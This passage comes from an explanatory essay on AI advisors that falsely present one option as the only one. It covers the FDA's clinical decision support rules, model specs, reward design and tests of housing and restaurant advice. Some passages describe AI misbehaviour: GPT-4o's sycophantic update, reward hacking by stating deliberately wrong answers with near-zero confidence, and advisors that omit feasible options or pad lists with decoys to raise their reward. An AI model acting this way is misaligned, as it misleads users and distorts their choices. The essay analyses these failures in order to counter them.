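The researchers choose ε by having people do the task at different settings and comparing the results. The random boost makes the average result change gradually with ε, so the result at one setting helps predict the results at nearby ones. Their search method divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and tries the midpoint of each. It drops the intervals whose midpoints do much worse than the best one, halves the rest, and repeats. Because the range includes both complete freedom and almost none,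 people who use the system should do at least as well, on average, as people alone or the agent alone if the search finds the best setting.

In a test of the system, 1,600 people recruited online each played ten rounds of a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out one burning tile, and the fire could spread from the others. The final score was the number of healthy tiles left. Burning tiles outside the permitted set stayed on the screen but were faded, and players could not select them.

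At the best setting, with ε at about 0.1, players using the system did 29.65% better than players without it and 2.31% better than the agent on its own. The researchers measured performance by the tiles lost to fire, giving slightly less weight to later losses. For every 100 tiles that people lost playing alone, the agent lost about 72 and people using the system lost about 70. Most of the improvement therefore came from the agent's skill, and the players' own choices added a little.

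Straitouri and colleagues suggest that people can contribute when they have information the software lacks, as when a doctor has talked to the patient. That probably does not explain the result in the game, where the agent also received the state of the board. The researchers do not identify the cause of the extra gain.

### Why a tested shortlist differs from an only-option claim

The fire game is good evidence that narrowing the options can help, but the system differs from the water manager's advisor in three ways. First, the researchers tested its exclusions against outcomes. If it had kept removing the tiles that most needed water, players would have lost more forest, and the search would have settled on a larger ε. A town builds only one plant, so nobody can tune the advice it gets by watching thousands of towns try each option.

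Players also still had a choice. A set containing only the top action would have reproduced the agent's own play, which did slightly worse than the best shortlist, so the result supports showing a few good options more than showing one. The system only ranked the faded tiles lower. It hid nothing and did not claim that those tiles were impossible to put out, whereas the advisor told the manager that the retrofit could not work and never mentioned the well.

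The experiment is a limited guide to advice because it covered one simple game in which every player had the same goal, while people in the town may disagree about whether low bills matter more than owning the supply. It also had no group that could see the shortlist but choose actions outside it, so it cannot show whether forbidding the other actions worked better than advising against them would have.

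### When more options make choosing harder

Another argument for short lists is *choice overload*, in which more options make people less satisfied with their choice or more likely to regret it or put off choosing. The evidence was mixed for years. One meta-analysis of 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants, found an average effect close to zero but large differences between experiments.

*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) looked for what explained those differences, using 99 results from 7,202 people. It found that a larger selection does more harm when the options are complex, the decision itself is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they want to choose with little effort. Once the analysis accounted for these conditions, the overall effect was significant.

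A busy water manager could meet all four conditions. The options differ in cost, delay and risk, and the council may not have decided how much it cares about each. However, most of the research is on shoppers, and researchers usually measure satisfaction or confidence, regret, delay and switching to another choice, none of which shows whether someone chose well. A manager who sees four serious options may feel less confident and put off signing the contract, but the delay could lead the manager to call an engineer.

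An advisor can also reduce overload without hiding anything by putting its recommendation first, giving each serious alternative a line, and offering more detail on request. Overload is a reason to keep the answer short, but it does not justify falsely claiming that no other option exists.

### When the single answer is correct

A single recommendation can have a drawback even when it is right. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players, including 36 with master titles. In some games, an AI tool showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged the moment as critical but did not suggest a move. The players also played games without help.

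Players who were told the best move did best on that move, but afterwards they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Those who received only an alert improved less at first, but they also played better on later moves. Both kinds of help were better than none. Expert players got more than 70% of the immediate benefit of being told the move from an alert alone, while weaker players gained less from alerts.

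The researchers conclude that direct instructions make most sense when they are reliable, the user has little expertise, or there is no time to think. Their example is a cockpit system that tells a pilot how to avoid a collision. The water manager has three years and can call on engineers, so an alert might be more useful than an instruction. The advisor could write, "Before you rule out the retrofit, find out how much of the contaminant the new filters remove." Chess is well suited to instructions, though, because a computer can identify the best move far more reliably than an advisor can choose a town's water supply.

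### How US regulators came to require lists

Medicine offers a real case in which the number of options affected how the law treated software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and many need its clearance or approval before sale. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

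1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The third criterion caused the dispute over single recommendations. In September 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave "a single, specific, selected output or solution rather than a list of options" (quoted in Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). The agency's reason was automation bias. It thought that people may be more likely to accept a single output as correct without considering other information, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support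 (CDS) Software Guidance*. That is plausible, but the experiments on over-reliance have not compared a single recommendation with a full list of feasible options.

Critics objected almost at once. The law firm Sidley argued in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2022) that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good when one outcome was by far the most probable. It also pointed out that all such software involves automation, so Congress could hardly have meant the risk of automation bias to disqualify it. McCarty reports in *FDA, industry coalition still at odds over September 2022 CDS final guidance* (2023) that opponents filed a formal petition within five months.

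According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), developers seemed to need a list of options for every situation, even if only one was appropriate. Two of the firm's lawyers, Danzis and Dworkin (2026), report in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* the complaint that the rule forced developers to "engineer artificial choice". Covington advises companies that benefit from lighter regulation, but the objection is strong, because a developer could meet a demand for several options by adding decoys, which would give the doctor a longer list without any more real choice.

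### What changed in 2026

The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January.

The FDA still reads the law to mean that software with a single specific output fails the third criterion, but it chooses not to act. As Gonzalez and Newberger note, this leaves the agency free to change its mind. The guidance pairs each example of software that the policy covers with a similar product that it does not. An official explained why the policy excludes each of the second products at a public briefing in March, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The table shows five of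 the pairs.

| Covered by the new policy | Still regulated as a device | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose infections | Analyses a signal |
| Proposes a treatment plan for cognitive impairment | Also analyses brain scans | Analyses an image |
| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Uses information that nobody can trace to accepted sources | Unsuitable information |
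| Recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain | Does the same for sudden back pain after an injury | Too little time to review |
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems | Predicts the risk in the next 24 hours | Too little time to review |

None of the regulated products in the examples falls outside the policy on the grounds that a second option was also appropriate. The examples show what data the software may use and how urgent the decision may be, but not how to tell whether there is only one option. At the briefing, the official introduced several of the examples by assuming that the software had one clinically appropriate output.

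Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". Danzis and Dworkin add that developers have no guidance on when the phrase applies. The closest thing to a standard is an example in which software may present a single diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable".

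That standard suits diagnosis better than treatment. Which disease a patient has is a question of fact, and a doctor can reasonably set aside very unlikely answers. But two antibiotics might both cure an infection and differ in price and side effects, which the patient may care about. A developer who decides that only one is appropriate could be making the patient's choice without anyone noticing.

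The policy also covers only software for health professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers fails the third criterion, however many options it offers, so the policy is no precedent for chatbots that advise households. The policy is a decision about regulation, and the guidance contains no evidence that doctors choose better with one recommendation than with several.

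### Urgent decisions need earlier checks

The FDA is still concerned about automation bias. It moved its discussion of the bias to the fourth criterion, which concerns independent review, though Arnold & Porter describe the discussion as removed. In the current text, the FDA says that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people do not have enough time to consider other information.

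For this reason, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion and remains a device. The official at the briefing said that software is not a device merely because it is used in acute care or warns of harm within 24 hours. It can meet the criterion if the professional has time to consider the basis for its recommendation.

Calling software a device does not ban it from giving urgent instructions. The classification is therefore compatible with the example of the pilot, where urgency was a reason for giving a single instruction, and with Sidley's argument that some urgent situations call for more automation. A doctor with two minutes cannot review the reasoning behind an alarm, so someone else has to review it in advance. Classifying the software as a device lets the FDA require evidence that it works before anyone has to rely on it.

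When there is time, the decision-maker can do much of the checking. The FDA recommends that exempt software describe its data and methods in plain language and point out missing patient information. To avoid overload, the software should present the most important information first and make further detail available. An official said at the briefing that software built on a language model could meet the fourth criterion if it gave professionals enough information to review its recommendations independently. The FDA does not specifically recommend that software list the options it rejected, though a doctor would need that list to judge whether there was really only one option.

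### Five questions to ask about "only"

The cases above suggest five questions for anyone who is told there is only one option. The table applies them to a pilot's collision warning and to the advice the water manager received.

| Question | "Climb now" | "Only the plant can be built" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | Other manoeuvres might work, but comparing them could be fatal | No, three other options are feasible |
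| Who checked it? | Engineers and regulators tested the system before pilots used it | Nobody but the advisor |
| Can the decision-maker see why the others failed? | Not in the time available | No, two are missing and the case against the retrofit is wrong |
| How urgent is the choice? | The pilot has seconds | The town has three years |
| Does it turn on facts or values? | Facts, because everyone wants to avoid a collision | Both, because the town must weigh bills against independence |

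The questions are not equally important. Urgency does not make a false only-option claim true, but it may justify a plain instruction such as "climb now", which needs no claim about the alternatives. Earlier testing can replace an explanation only when the person being advised has no time to read one. The manager has plenty of time, so the advisor should give its reasons.

In the town with the contaminated neighbour and the dry well, a good answer might read: "Only the plant can meet the limit. Your neighbour's water has the same contaminant, the test bore was dry, and the best filter that fits the old building removes 60% when you need 75%. The law rules out an extension and household filters." This answer claims there is only one option, but the manager can check each reason with a laboratory, a driller, an engineer or a lawyer. If a supplier later sells a smaller, more effective filter,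 the manager will know which part of the advice to reconsider.

The last question matters even when every fact is right. An advisor might correctly tell the original town that only a new plant would give it both its own supply and a modern building, but nobody has decided that the town needs both. That goal is for the council to set, just as the mission in the Afghanistan review was for the president to set. The advisor should therefore state the goal as a condition, as in "If you want a modern plant that you own, you will have to build one."

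## Training and instructing models to offer real alternatives

Developers can influence whether a model tells the water manager about all four feasible options. They can write rules for the model, reward certain answers in training and add instructions to each conversation. So far they have mostly used these methods to address related problems, such as flattery and overconfidence. No published study appears to have trained a model on whether the options it calls infeasible really are.

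### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version forbids models from steering users towards an agenda, and it counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as steering. By default, models must also not mislead people by "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding". An advisor that hid the new well would break this rule. An advisor that knows about blending but doesn't think to mention it might not, because the rule is about deliberate withholding.

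The passage closest to the manager's problem is about users who may be acting against their own long-term goals. OpenAI wants models to point this out, including by "suggesting alternative courses of action". In its example, someone who has been saving for a house asks for a resignation letter because they plan to quit the next day. In the good answer, the model reminds them of the house and offers other paths to consider first. A manager who asks for help with a new plant isn't obviously making a mistake, so this rule may not lead a model to mention the neighbour's water.

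OpenAI tells models to express doubt when it would or should affect what the user does, and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. When to hedge also depends on how much better each outcome is than the next. Suppose the five outcomes score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the model has probability p of being right. A confident answer then scores 4p on average, a hedged answer 1 + 2p, and no answer 2. A confident answer scores highest when p is above 50% and no answer scores highest when it is below, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead of 0, confidence is best only above 83%, and hedging is best between 50% and 83%. A model that is 70% sure the retrofit would fail should therefore hedge under the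 second set of scores but answer confidently under the first.

The rules on uncertainty and on suggesting alternatives are also only "guidelines", so context can override them. A manager who writes "just tell me what to build" might override both without meaning to. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also instruct a model to argue from one point of view, and the user may not know. A firm that sells treatment plants could therefore offer an advisor that favours them, although OpenAI's usage policies prohibit some forms of intentional deception.

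OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". This value addresses the problem more directly than a ban on steering does, because a manager who never hears about the well cannot choose it. The writer Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the older rules are probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants.

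Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. In announcing a new version, Anthropic wrote that Claude should speak frankly and "treat users like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". The announcement does not mention offering alternatives. An analysis in Lawfare describes a further aim, that Claude present balanced perspectives instead of advocating. An advisor can be both frank and balanced only if it separates its preference from its account of what is possible. For example, it might tell the manager to build the plant but also set out the other choices.

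Claude itself uses the constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible answers, so a sentence in the constitution about naming feasible alternatives could affect training quite directly. But the model doing the ranking would have to notice when an answer omits a feasible alternative, and it may overlook the same alternatives as the model being trained.

Published rules describe an aim that models do not always meet. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes the Spec zero to three months ahead of what its models do. When OpenAI tested its models against the rules, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These averages cover everything from tone to safety, so a model could score well and still regularly leave out feasible options.

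### When user ratings reward agreement

Training can make a model break its developer's own rules. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, cites the episode as an example of a model's behavior differing from those rules.

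OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks happened. OpenAI trains models on a weighted mix of rewards for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

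An invented example shows how little it can take. Suppose an answer that sets out all four water options scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while an answer that praises the plant scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the fuller answer leads by

0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w.

The lead disappears once w passes one-third. From there, tuning can turn a small gap in reward into a large gap in how often the model gives each answer.

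A more basic weakness of user ratings is that the manager rates the answer a minute after reading it, years before anyone knows how the plant has turned out. A confident answer with one clear recommendation may also be pleasant to read even when it leaves things out. More ratings of the same kind would not fix either problem.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It has since called that the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

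The explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the update combined several changes, including some to the model's memory of past conversations, so the effect of the ratings alone is uncertain. The case concerns agreement and flattery, and OpenAI did not report whether the model also listed fewer options.

### Rewarding honest confidence

The usual way to train models to reason gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. A lucky guess scores the same as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake, so a model loses nothing by always guessing and sounding sure. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) changed the reward so that it also depends on the model's confidence, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

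The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the squared error behind the Brier score. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

To see why honesty scores best, suppose an answer has probability p of being correct. The expected reward is

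p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. If an advisor has a 70% chance of being right that the retrofit would fail, its expected reward is 0.49 for saying 70%, 0.45 for saying 50% and 0.40 for claiming certainty. Under the usual reward, it would be 0.70 whatever confidence the advisor stated.

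The choice of penalty matters. Another standard measure, the logarithmic score, also favours honest probabilities, but its penalties have no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the loophole this opens, in which a model gives a wrong answer on purpose and reports almost no confidence in it. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer has an expected reward of

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

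At p = 0.5 this is about −0.19, whereas an answer that is certainly wrong, stated with zero confidence, scores 0. Deliberate nonsense therefore scores higher than an honest attempt whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. With the squared error, the honest attempt scores p², which is always above zero.

Damani and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to learn when it lacked the information to answer. An advisor faces a similar problem when the manager hasn't said how much of the contaminant the new filters remove.

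| | Correct, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Correct, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR removed almost all of the calibration error on the task used for training, with little loss of accuracy. On other tasks, training with the usual reward left the model worse calibrated than before, while RLCR roughly halved the original error, to an average of 0.21. That is still large, since a model with a gap of that size could assign 90% confidence to answers that are right about 69% of the time.

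All the tasks had answers that a computer could check, but nobody can check that way whether a town's retrofit would have worked. The method also scores the model's confidence only in the claims it chooses to make. Suppose an advisor is 99% sure that the legal extension and the household filters are infeasible and 70% sure that the retrofit is. If trainers averaged the reward over the options it discussed, the advisor could expect 0.98 for mentioning only the first two and 0.82 for mentioning all three. It would earn a higher reward by leaving out the retrofit, the option the manager most needs to ask an engineer about.

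The manager may not see even well-calibrated percentages, because OpenAI's default rule is for models to express doubt in ordinary words. Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a model's hedging phrases shifts from one kind of question to another, so some of the calibration could be lost when percentages are put into words.

### Rewarding a set of options

Damani and colleagues mostly train a model to give one answer and a confidence level for it, since scoring every possible answer is generally impractical. But the manager needs several answers. The obvious reward, one point for each option listed, is easy to cheat because the advisor could propose the same plant on four different sites to earn four points.

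The table compares three ways of scoring a list of options for the town. The second gives a point only for each feasible option that differs from the others. The third also subtracts a point for each infeasible or duplicate option.

| Options presented as feasible | One point per option | One point per distinct feasible option | The same, minus one for each duplicate or infeasible option |
|---|---|---|---|
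| The plant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The plant on four sites | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| The plant, retrofit, neighbour's water and new well | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Those four, the legal extension and the household filters | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The first rule gives the highest score to the list with two options that can't work. The second gives the last two lists the same score, so it doesn't discourage a model from including the extension when the model is uncertain about it. Only the third rule lowers a list's score for padding.

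The size of the penalty then determines how cautious the advisor becomes. If an infeasible option costs c points, and the advisor thinks an option has probability p of being feasible, adding it is worth

p − c(1 − p),

which is positive when p is above c/(1 + c). Take a retrofit with a 70% chance of working. With a penalty of 1, the advisor gains 0.4 points by listing it. With a penalty of 3, it loses 0.2 and will leave the retrofit out. A harsh enough penalty brings back the single recommendation. A dead end usually costs the manager a phone call to an engineer, while a missing option could cost the town millions, which is an argument for a mild penalty.

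A person or program also has to spot the duplicates. If another language model does this and misses 30% of them, each duplicate has a 30% chance of earning a point and a 70% chance of incurring the penalty. The penalty then has to be more than 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43 points, for duplicates to lower the score on average.

Decoys are harder to exclude because they can be both feasible and different from the other options, as bringing in the neighbour's water by tanker truck is. One remedy is to score a list by its best option for each set of priorities the council might have. Suppose a council that wants independence values the plant at 10 and the neighbour's piped water at 4, while a council that wants low bills values them at 6 and 10. If the advisor considers the two councils equally likely, the plant alone scores 8 on average and the piped water alone scores 7. Listing both scores 10, since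 either council can take its favourite. Adding the tanker doesn't raise the score, because neither council would choose it, so even a small penalty for each option listed would keep it out.

With the same figures, if trainers reward only the best single recommendation, a model learns to propose the plant every time because 8 is higher than 7, even though half the councils would have preferred the water.

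Trainers could also combine this approach with RLCR's squared error. The advisor would give each option a probability of being feasible, so it could list a doubtful option without fully endorsing it. Any option it never mentioned would count as zero, so omitting a feasible option would be penalized as much as calling it infeasible. The original advisor was certain about the plant, dismissed the retrofit and omitted the neighbour and the well, so its total error would be 3. An advisor that called all six ideas certain to work would have an error of 2. One that was certain and correct about the plant and the two infeasible ideas, and gave each of the other three a 70% chance, would have an error of 3 × 0.3² = 0.27.

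All of these rewards require trainers to know which options are feasible. If their list omits a feasible option, such as the well, they will train the model to omit it too. Asking the model for several answers at once, as in Verbalized Sampling, doesn't require such a list, but it also doesn't check whether the extra options would work.

### Presenting the range of reasonable views

Some researchers train models to represent a range of opinions instead of one. They call the goal *Overton pluralism*, after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a society regards as acceptable. A model meets the goal if its answer to a contested question includes all the reasonable views. This resembles coverage, but applies to views instead of feasible courses of action.

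Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, models should similarly present the strongest arguments for each position on questions with several perspectives, giving each more attention the more widely accepted and better supported it is. In one example, a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The good answer gives the advantages and drawbacks of both and offers more detail on either, while the bad one argues only for adoption.

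The good answer treats the two options the user named evenly, but it doesn't mention a third, such as taking a dog from an owner who can no longer keep it. A manager who asked whether to build a plant or retrofit the old one could get an equally fair comparison and still not hear about the neighbour. Training a model to treat the views in a question fairly won't necessarily teach it to look for other options.

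Giving options attention in proportion to their acceptance could even make the omission worse. If nearly every engineering article recommends a new plant, the advisor will give blending a line at most, however well it suits this town. The opposite danger is false balance. People may reasonably disagree about whether independence is worth higher bills, but a bore that has come up dry is not a feasible well, even if some residents still believe in it. OpenAI allows for this by telling models to answer plainly when there is no valid opposing view. An advisor therefore has to separate factual questions from questions about values before deciding how many sides to present.

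### Training against flattery

After withdrawing a GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to refine its training and standing instructions to steer models away from sycophancy. Under its 2025 rules, the facts in an answer to an objective question should not change with the user's phrasing. To train for this, trainers could write the same request twice, once from a manager who likes a proposed retrofit and once from a manager who doesn't, and reward the model for giving both the same facts.

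That reward pushes the effect of the user's leaning (d, in Pradhan and colleagues' terms) towards zero, but it doesn't limit the pull of the model's own position (m). An advisor that wrongly tells both managers the retrofit is impossible has a d of zero and would get the full reward. Rewarding consistency helps only if trainers also reward correct answers on questions of fact. On questions of value, they would also need to penalise a strong m, or at least require the model to present its preference as a preference.

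A cruder approach is to reward disagreement. If the user is mistaken in every training example, a model can score perfectly by contradicting everyone. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong in the Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues used to measure sycophancy. Those posts work for measurement, but a model trained on them alone could learn to condemn people who had done nothing wrong. Trainers would need to mix in cases where the user is right, such as when a manager's favourite option is the best one.

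Correcting a model's tendency to flatter users might lead it to challenge only those who disagree with it, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when advising on whether to stand up in a taxiing plane. Pradhan and colleagues report that when the user leaned towards standing, the model began, "Let's stress-test that view rather than just confirm it." When the user leaned towards staying seated, it called the user's instinct "well-supported". The first reply reads like a deliberate effort to avoid flattery. The difference did no harm here, because staying seated is sound advice. Training against sycophancy might have caused it, but this is a guess, since the experiment compared finished models and did not vary how they were trained.

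Editing a model's internal state is another possible remedy, but in experiments it reduced the model's own leaning partly by making the advice follow the user's leaning.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed a different form of advice, which he calls *evaluative AI*. The system gives evidence for and against each option a person is considering and lets the person decide, instead of recommending one option and defending it. Asked about the retrofit, it might reply that the filters should remove about 80% of the contaminant and the work would meet the deadline, but the old plant would have to close for two weeks.

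This would help when an advisor wrongly calls an option infeasible. If it mistakenly used the figure for an older filter, it would have to present "removes 70%" as evidence against the retrofit, where an engineer could see the mistake and correct it. The engineer couldn't do that if the advisor said only "unworkable". Stating the evidence also leaves the tradeoff between bills and independence with the council.

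It would help less with omitted options. If the manager lists only the plant and the retrofit, the system will give careful evidence about those two and never mention the well. The system can also slant the evidence. In Betley and colleagues' experiment on career advice, the Claude models slanted their accounts of research without recommending anything.

It is also hard to get a language model to weigh evidence instead of arguing, because models can make a strong case for almost either side of a question when a user asks them to. An advisor that did this for every option would make the legal extension sound nearly as promising as the retrofit, and the manager would be no better able to tell them apart. The advisor therefore needs to indicate how much each piece of evidence matters. For example, a law that forbids extensions rules that option out completely, whereas a two-week plant closure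 is a drawback to weigh.

Without a recommendation, the person also has to do more of the reasoning. In the chess experiment, weaker players gained less from an alert than strong ones did, and a manager without an engineering background might similarly struggle with five lists of evidence. Reticence is easier to defend in an example from OpenAI's 2025 rules, in which a user asks whether to break up with someone. The good answer begins "Only you can decide what's right for you" and includes a question about what has changed in the relationship. The same reply would be useless to the water manager, who mostly needs facts. As a compromise, the advisor could give the evidence for every option first, then its own recommendation and the reason for it.

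### Instructions instead of training

Instructions are faster to change than training. When GPT-4o's flattery became clear, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation late on a Sunday night, which it says reduced much of the harm. Restoring the earlier model took about another day. Any company that offers an advisor to water managers could add a standing instruction in the same way, without access to the model's training:

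"List each distinct way to meet the user's goal. If you call an option infeasible, name the limit it breaks and say how sure you are. Say which kinds of option you have not considered."

The first sentence addresses omission, the second addresses false infeasibility, and the third addresses the impression that the list is complete. But an instruction can only bring out what the model can produce, and it may have side effects. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even with their best rewordings, the most common idea still appeared in about a third of the answers. In Yang and Wang's tests, inviting models to reject flawed problems led one model to reject some sound ones too. Asking an advisor to name the limit that each option breaks might likewise lead it to name limits that do not exist.

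Developers also have reasons to keep answers short. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that a March update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced both unnecessary "caveats" and "overly declarative phrasing". Reducing declarative phrasing could make an advisor less likely to call an option the "only" one. But reducing caveats could remove its statement that it hasn't looked into other sources of water, unless training teaches the model which caveats the reader needs. An August update to the Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and, according to the same notes, clarified how models should handle false premises. That guidance would apply when a manager writes "since a new plant is our only option" but other options exist.

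### What training on feasibility would involve

Peng and colleagues' work on telling solvable mathematics problems from unsolvable ones is the closest anyone has come to training models on feasibility. RLCR could make a model's confidence in such judgements better calibrated. Neither method has trained a model to recommend one course of action while describing the others accurately, and it is unclear whether skills learned on mathematics would carry over to that task. Models trained with RLCR were much less well calibrated outside their training task, even on questions with definite answers.

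Trainers could start with planning problems that have several solutions a computer can verify. They would ask the model for a recommendation, without mentioning feasibility, and penalise it for wrongly dismissing any of the other solutions. The training set would also need problems with exactly one solution, or the model would learn that there is always an alternative. It should include problems where a tempting alternative narrowly fails as well, so that the model still learns to rule options out. This method wouldn't cover facts that no program can verify, such as whether a neighbouring council is willing to sell, but trainers could reward the model for naming the person the user should ask.

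## Testing whether an advisor's alternatives are real

The strongest test of an advisor compares its answers with a complete list of the feasible options. Nobody has such a list for the water manager's town, but researchers can build one for some other decisions, such as choosing a flat or a restaurant.

### Flats with known rents and commutes

Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, tested AI housing advice for New York. (This is not the Lo who co-wrote the study of investment advice.) Lo wrote requests from 150 invented renters, each with a maximum rent, a minimum number of bedrooms and a longest acceptable commute. With each request, the model received 120 real listings and had to pick five. Forty listings met all three limits, and each of the other 80 broke exactly one by a small margin.

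The models nearly always kept to the limits. GPT-5.6 Luna, which Lo tested most, broke a limit in 1.8% of its recommendations, while random picks would have broken one 66.6% of the time. But for 39.0% of its recommendations, it had received another suitable listing that was at least as good on rent, commute and bedrooms, and better on at least one of them. The better listing was typically $900 a month cheaper and 3.5 minutes closer to work. A renter who saw only the five recommendations would have had no reason to suspect this.

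To say that an advisor chose badly, a researcher usually has to assume how much the renter would pay for a shorter commute. Dominance makes this unnecessary. Suppose flat A costs $2,500 a month with a 30-minute commute, and flat B has the same number of bedrooms but costs $2,900 with a 35-minute commute. If the renter puts a weight a on each dollar and b on each minute, A is better by

400a + 5b,

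which is positive whatever the weights are, as long as the renter dislikes both paying and commuting. B could still have better light or a better landlord, so a dominated recommendation is hard to justify on the stated criteria but is not always a mistake. Lo's rate also counts a listing as dominated when the one that beats it is among the same five recommendations. A renter who sees both may lose nothing, so 39.0% probably overstates how often renters would miss a better flat.

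The rate also depends on how many listings the model receives. Suppose n flats have the same number of bedrooms, and rent and commute are unrelated. Sort the flats from cheapest to most expensive. The k-th flat escapes dominance only if it has the shortest commute of the first k, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected number of undominated flats is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

That is about 3.6 out of 20 flats, or 18%, but only about 5 out of 80, or 6%. The same careless advisor would look worse with the longer list. Real dominance is less common because cheaper flats tend to be further out, but the pattern is the same. When Lo varied the lists, the dominance rate rose from 17.6% with 20 suitable listings to 51.1% with about 89, but the extra rent, compared with the five listings that best fitted the renter's stated priority, stayed between $518 and $564 a month. A dominance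 rate means little without a description of the list, and the extra cost is a better figure to compare across tests.

Lo also checked whether the model had misunderstood what renters wanted. Lo changed one sentence so that rent mattered most instead of commuting time, and the typical recommended rent fell by $646 a month. The model had followed the instruction, but its picks still cost $606 more than the five cheapest suitable listings. An exact rule, to minimise rent and use the commute only to break ties within $50, made no useful difference. Claude Opus 5 behaved much the same way.

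In the last experiment, every listing was suitable and the model had the same exact rule. Only the length of the list changed.

| Suitable listings supplied | Answers that included the cheapest | Extra rent compared with the five cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.7% | $111 |
| 20 | 72.4% | $356 |
| 40 | 57.1% | $465 |
| 80 | 53.5% | $419 |

This is direct evidence that a model can omit options from a list it was given. An advisor that receives a long engineering survey might likewise leave out an option described in it. Ordinary software can easily sort flats by rent, and Lo recommends using it whenever the user's rule is exact. The experiment does not show how often housing apps mislead renters, because those apps also search for listings, and Lo's lists contained far more near misses than a normal search would return. The models also never had to say that the listings they passed over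 were unsuitable.

### A census of restaurants

An advisor usually has to find the options itself. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, tested this with a list of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali. With web search on, Pitenin asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 96 questions, several times each, from imagined visitors such as a couple planning a date or a family with children. In 2,208 answers, the four systems never recommended 85.6% of the venues. Even among venues with at least 50 ratings, they never recommended 72.6%.

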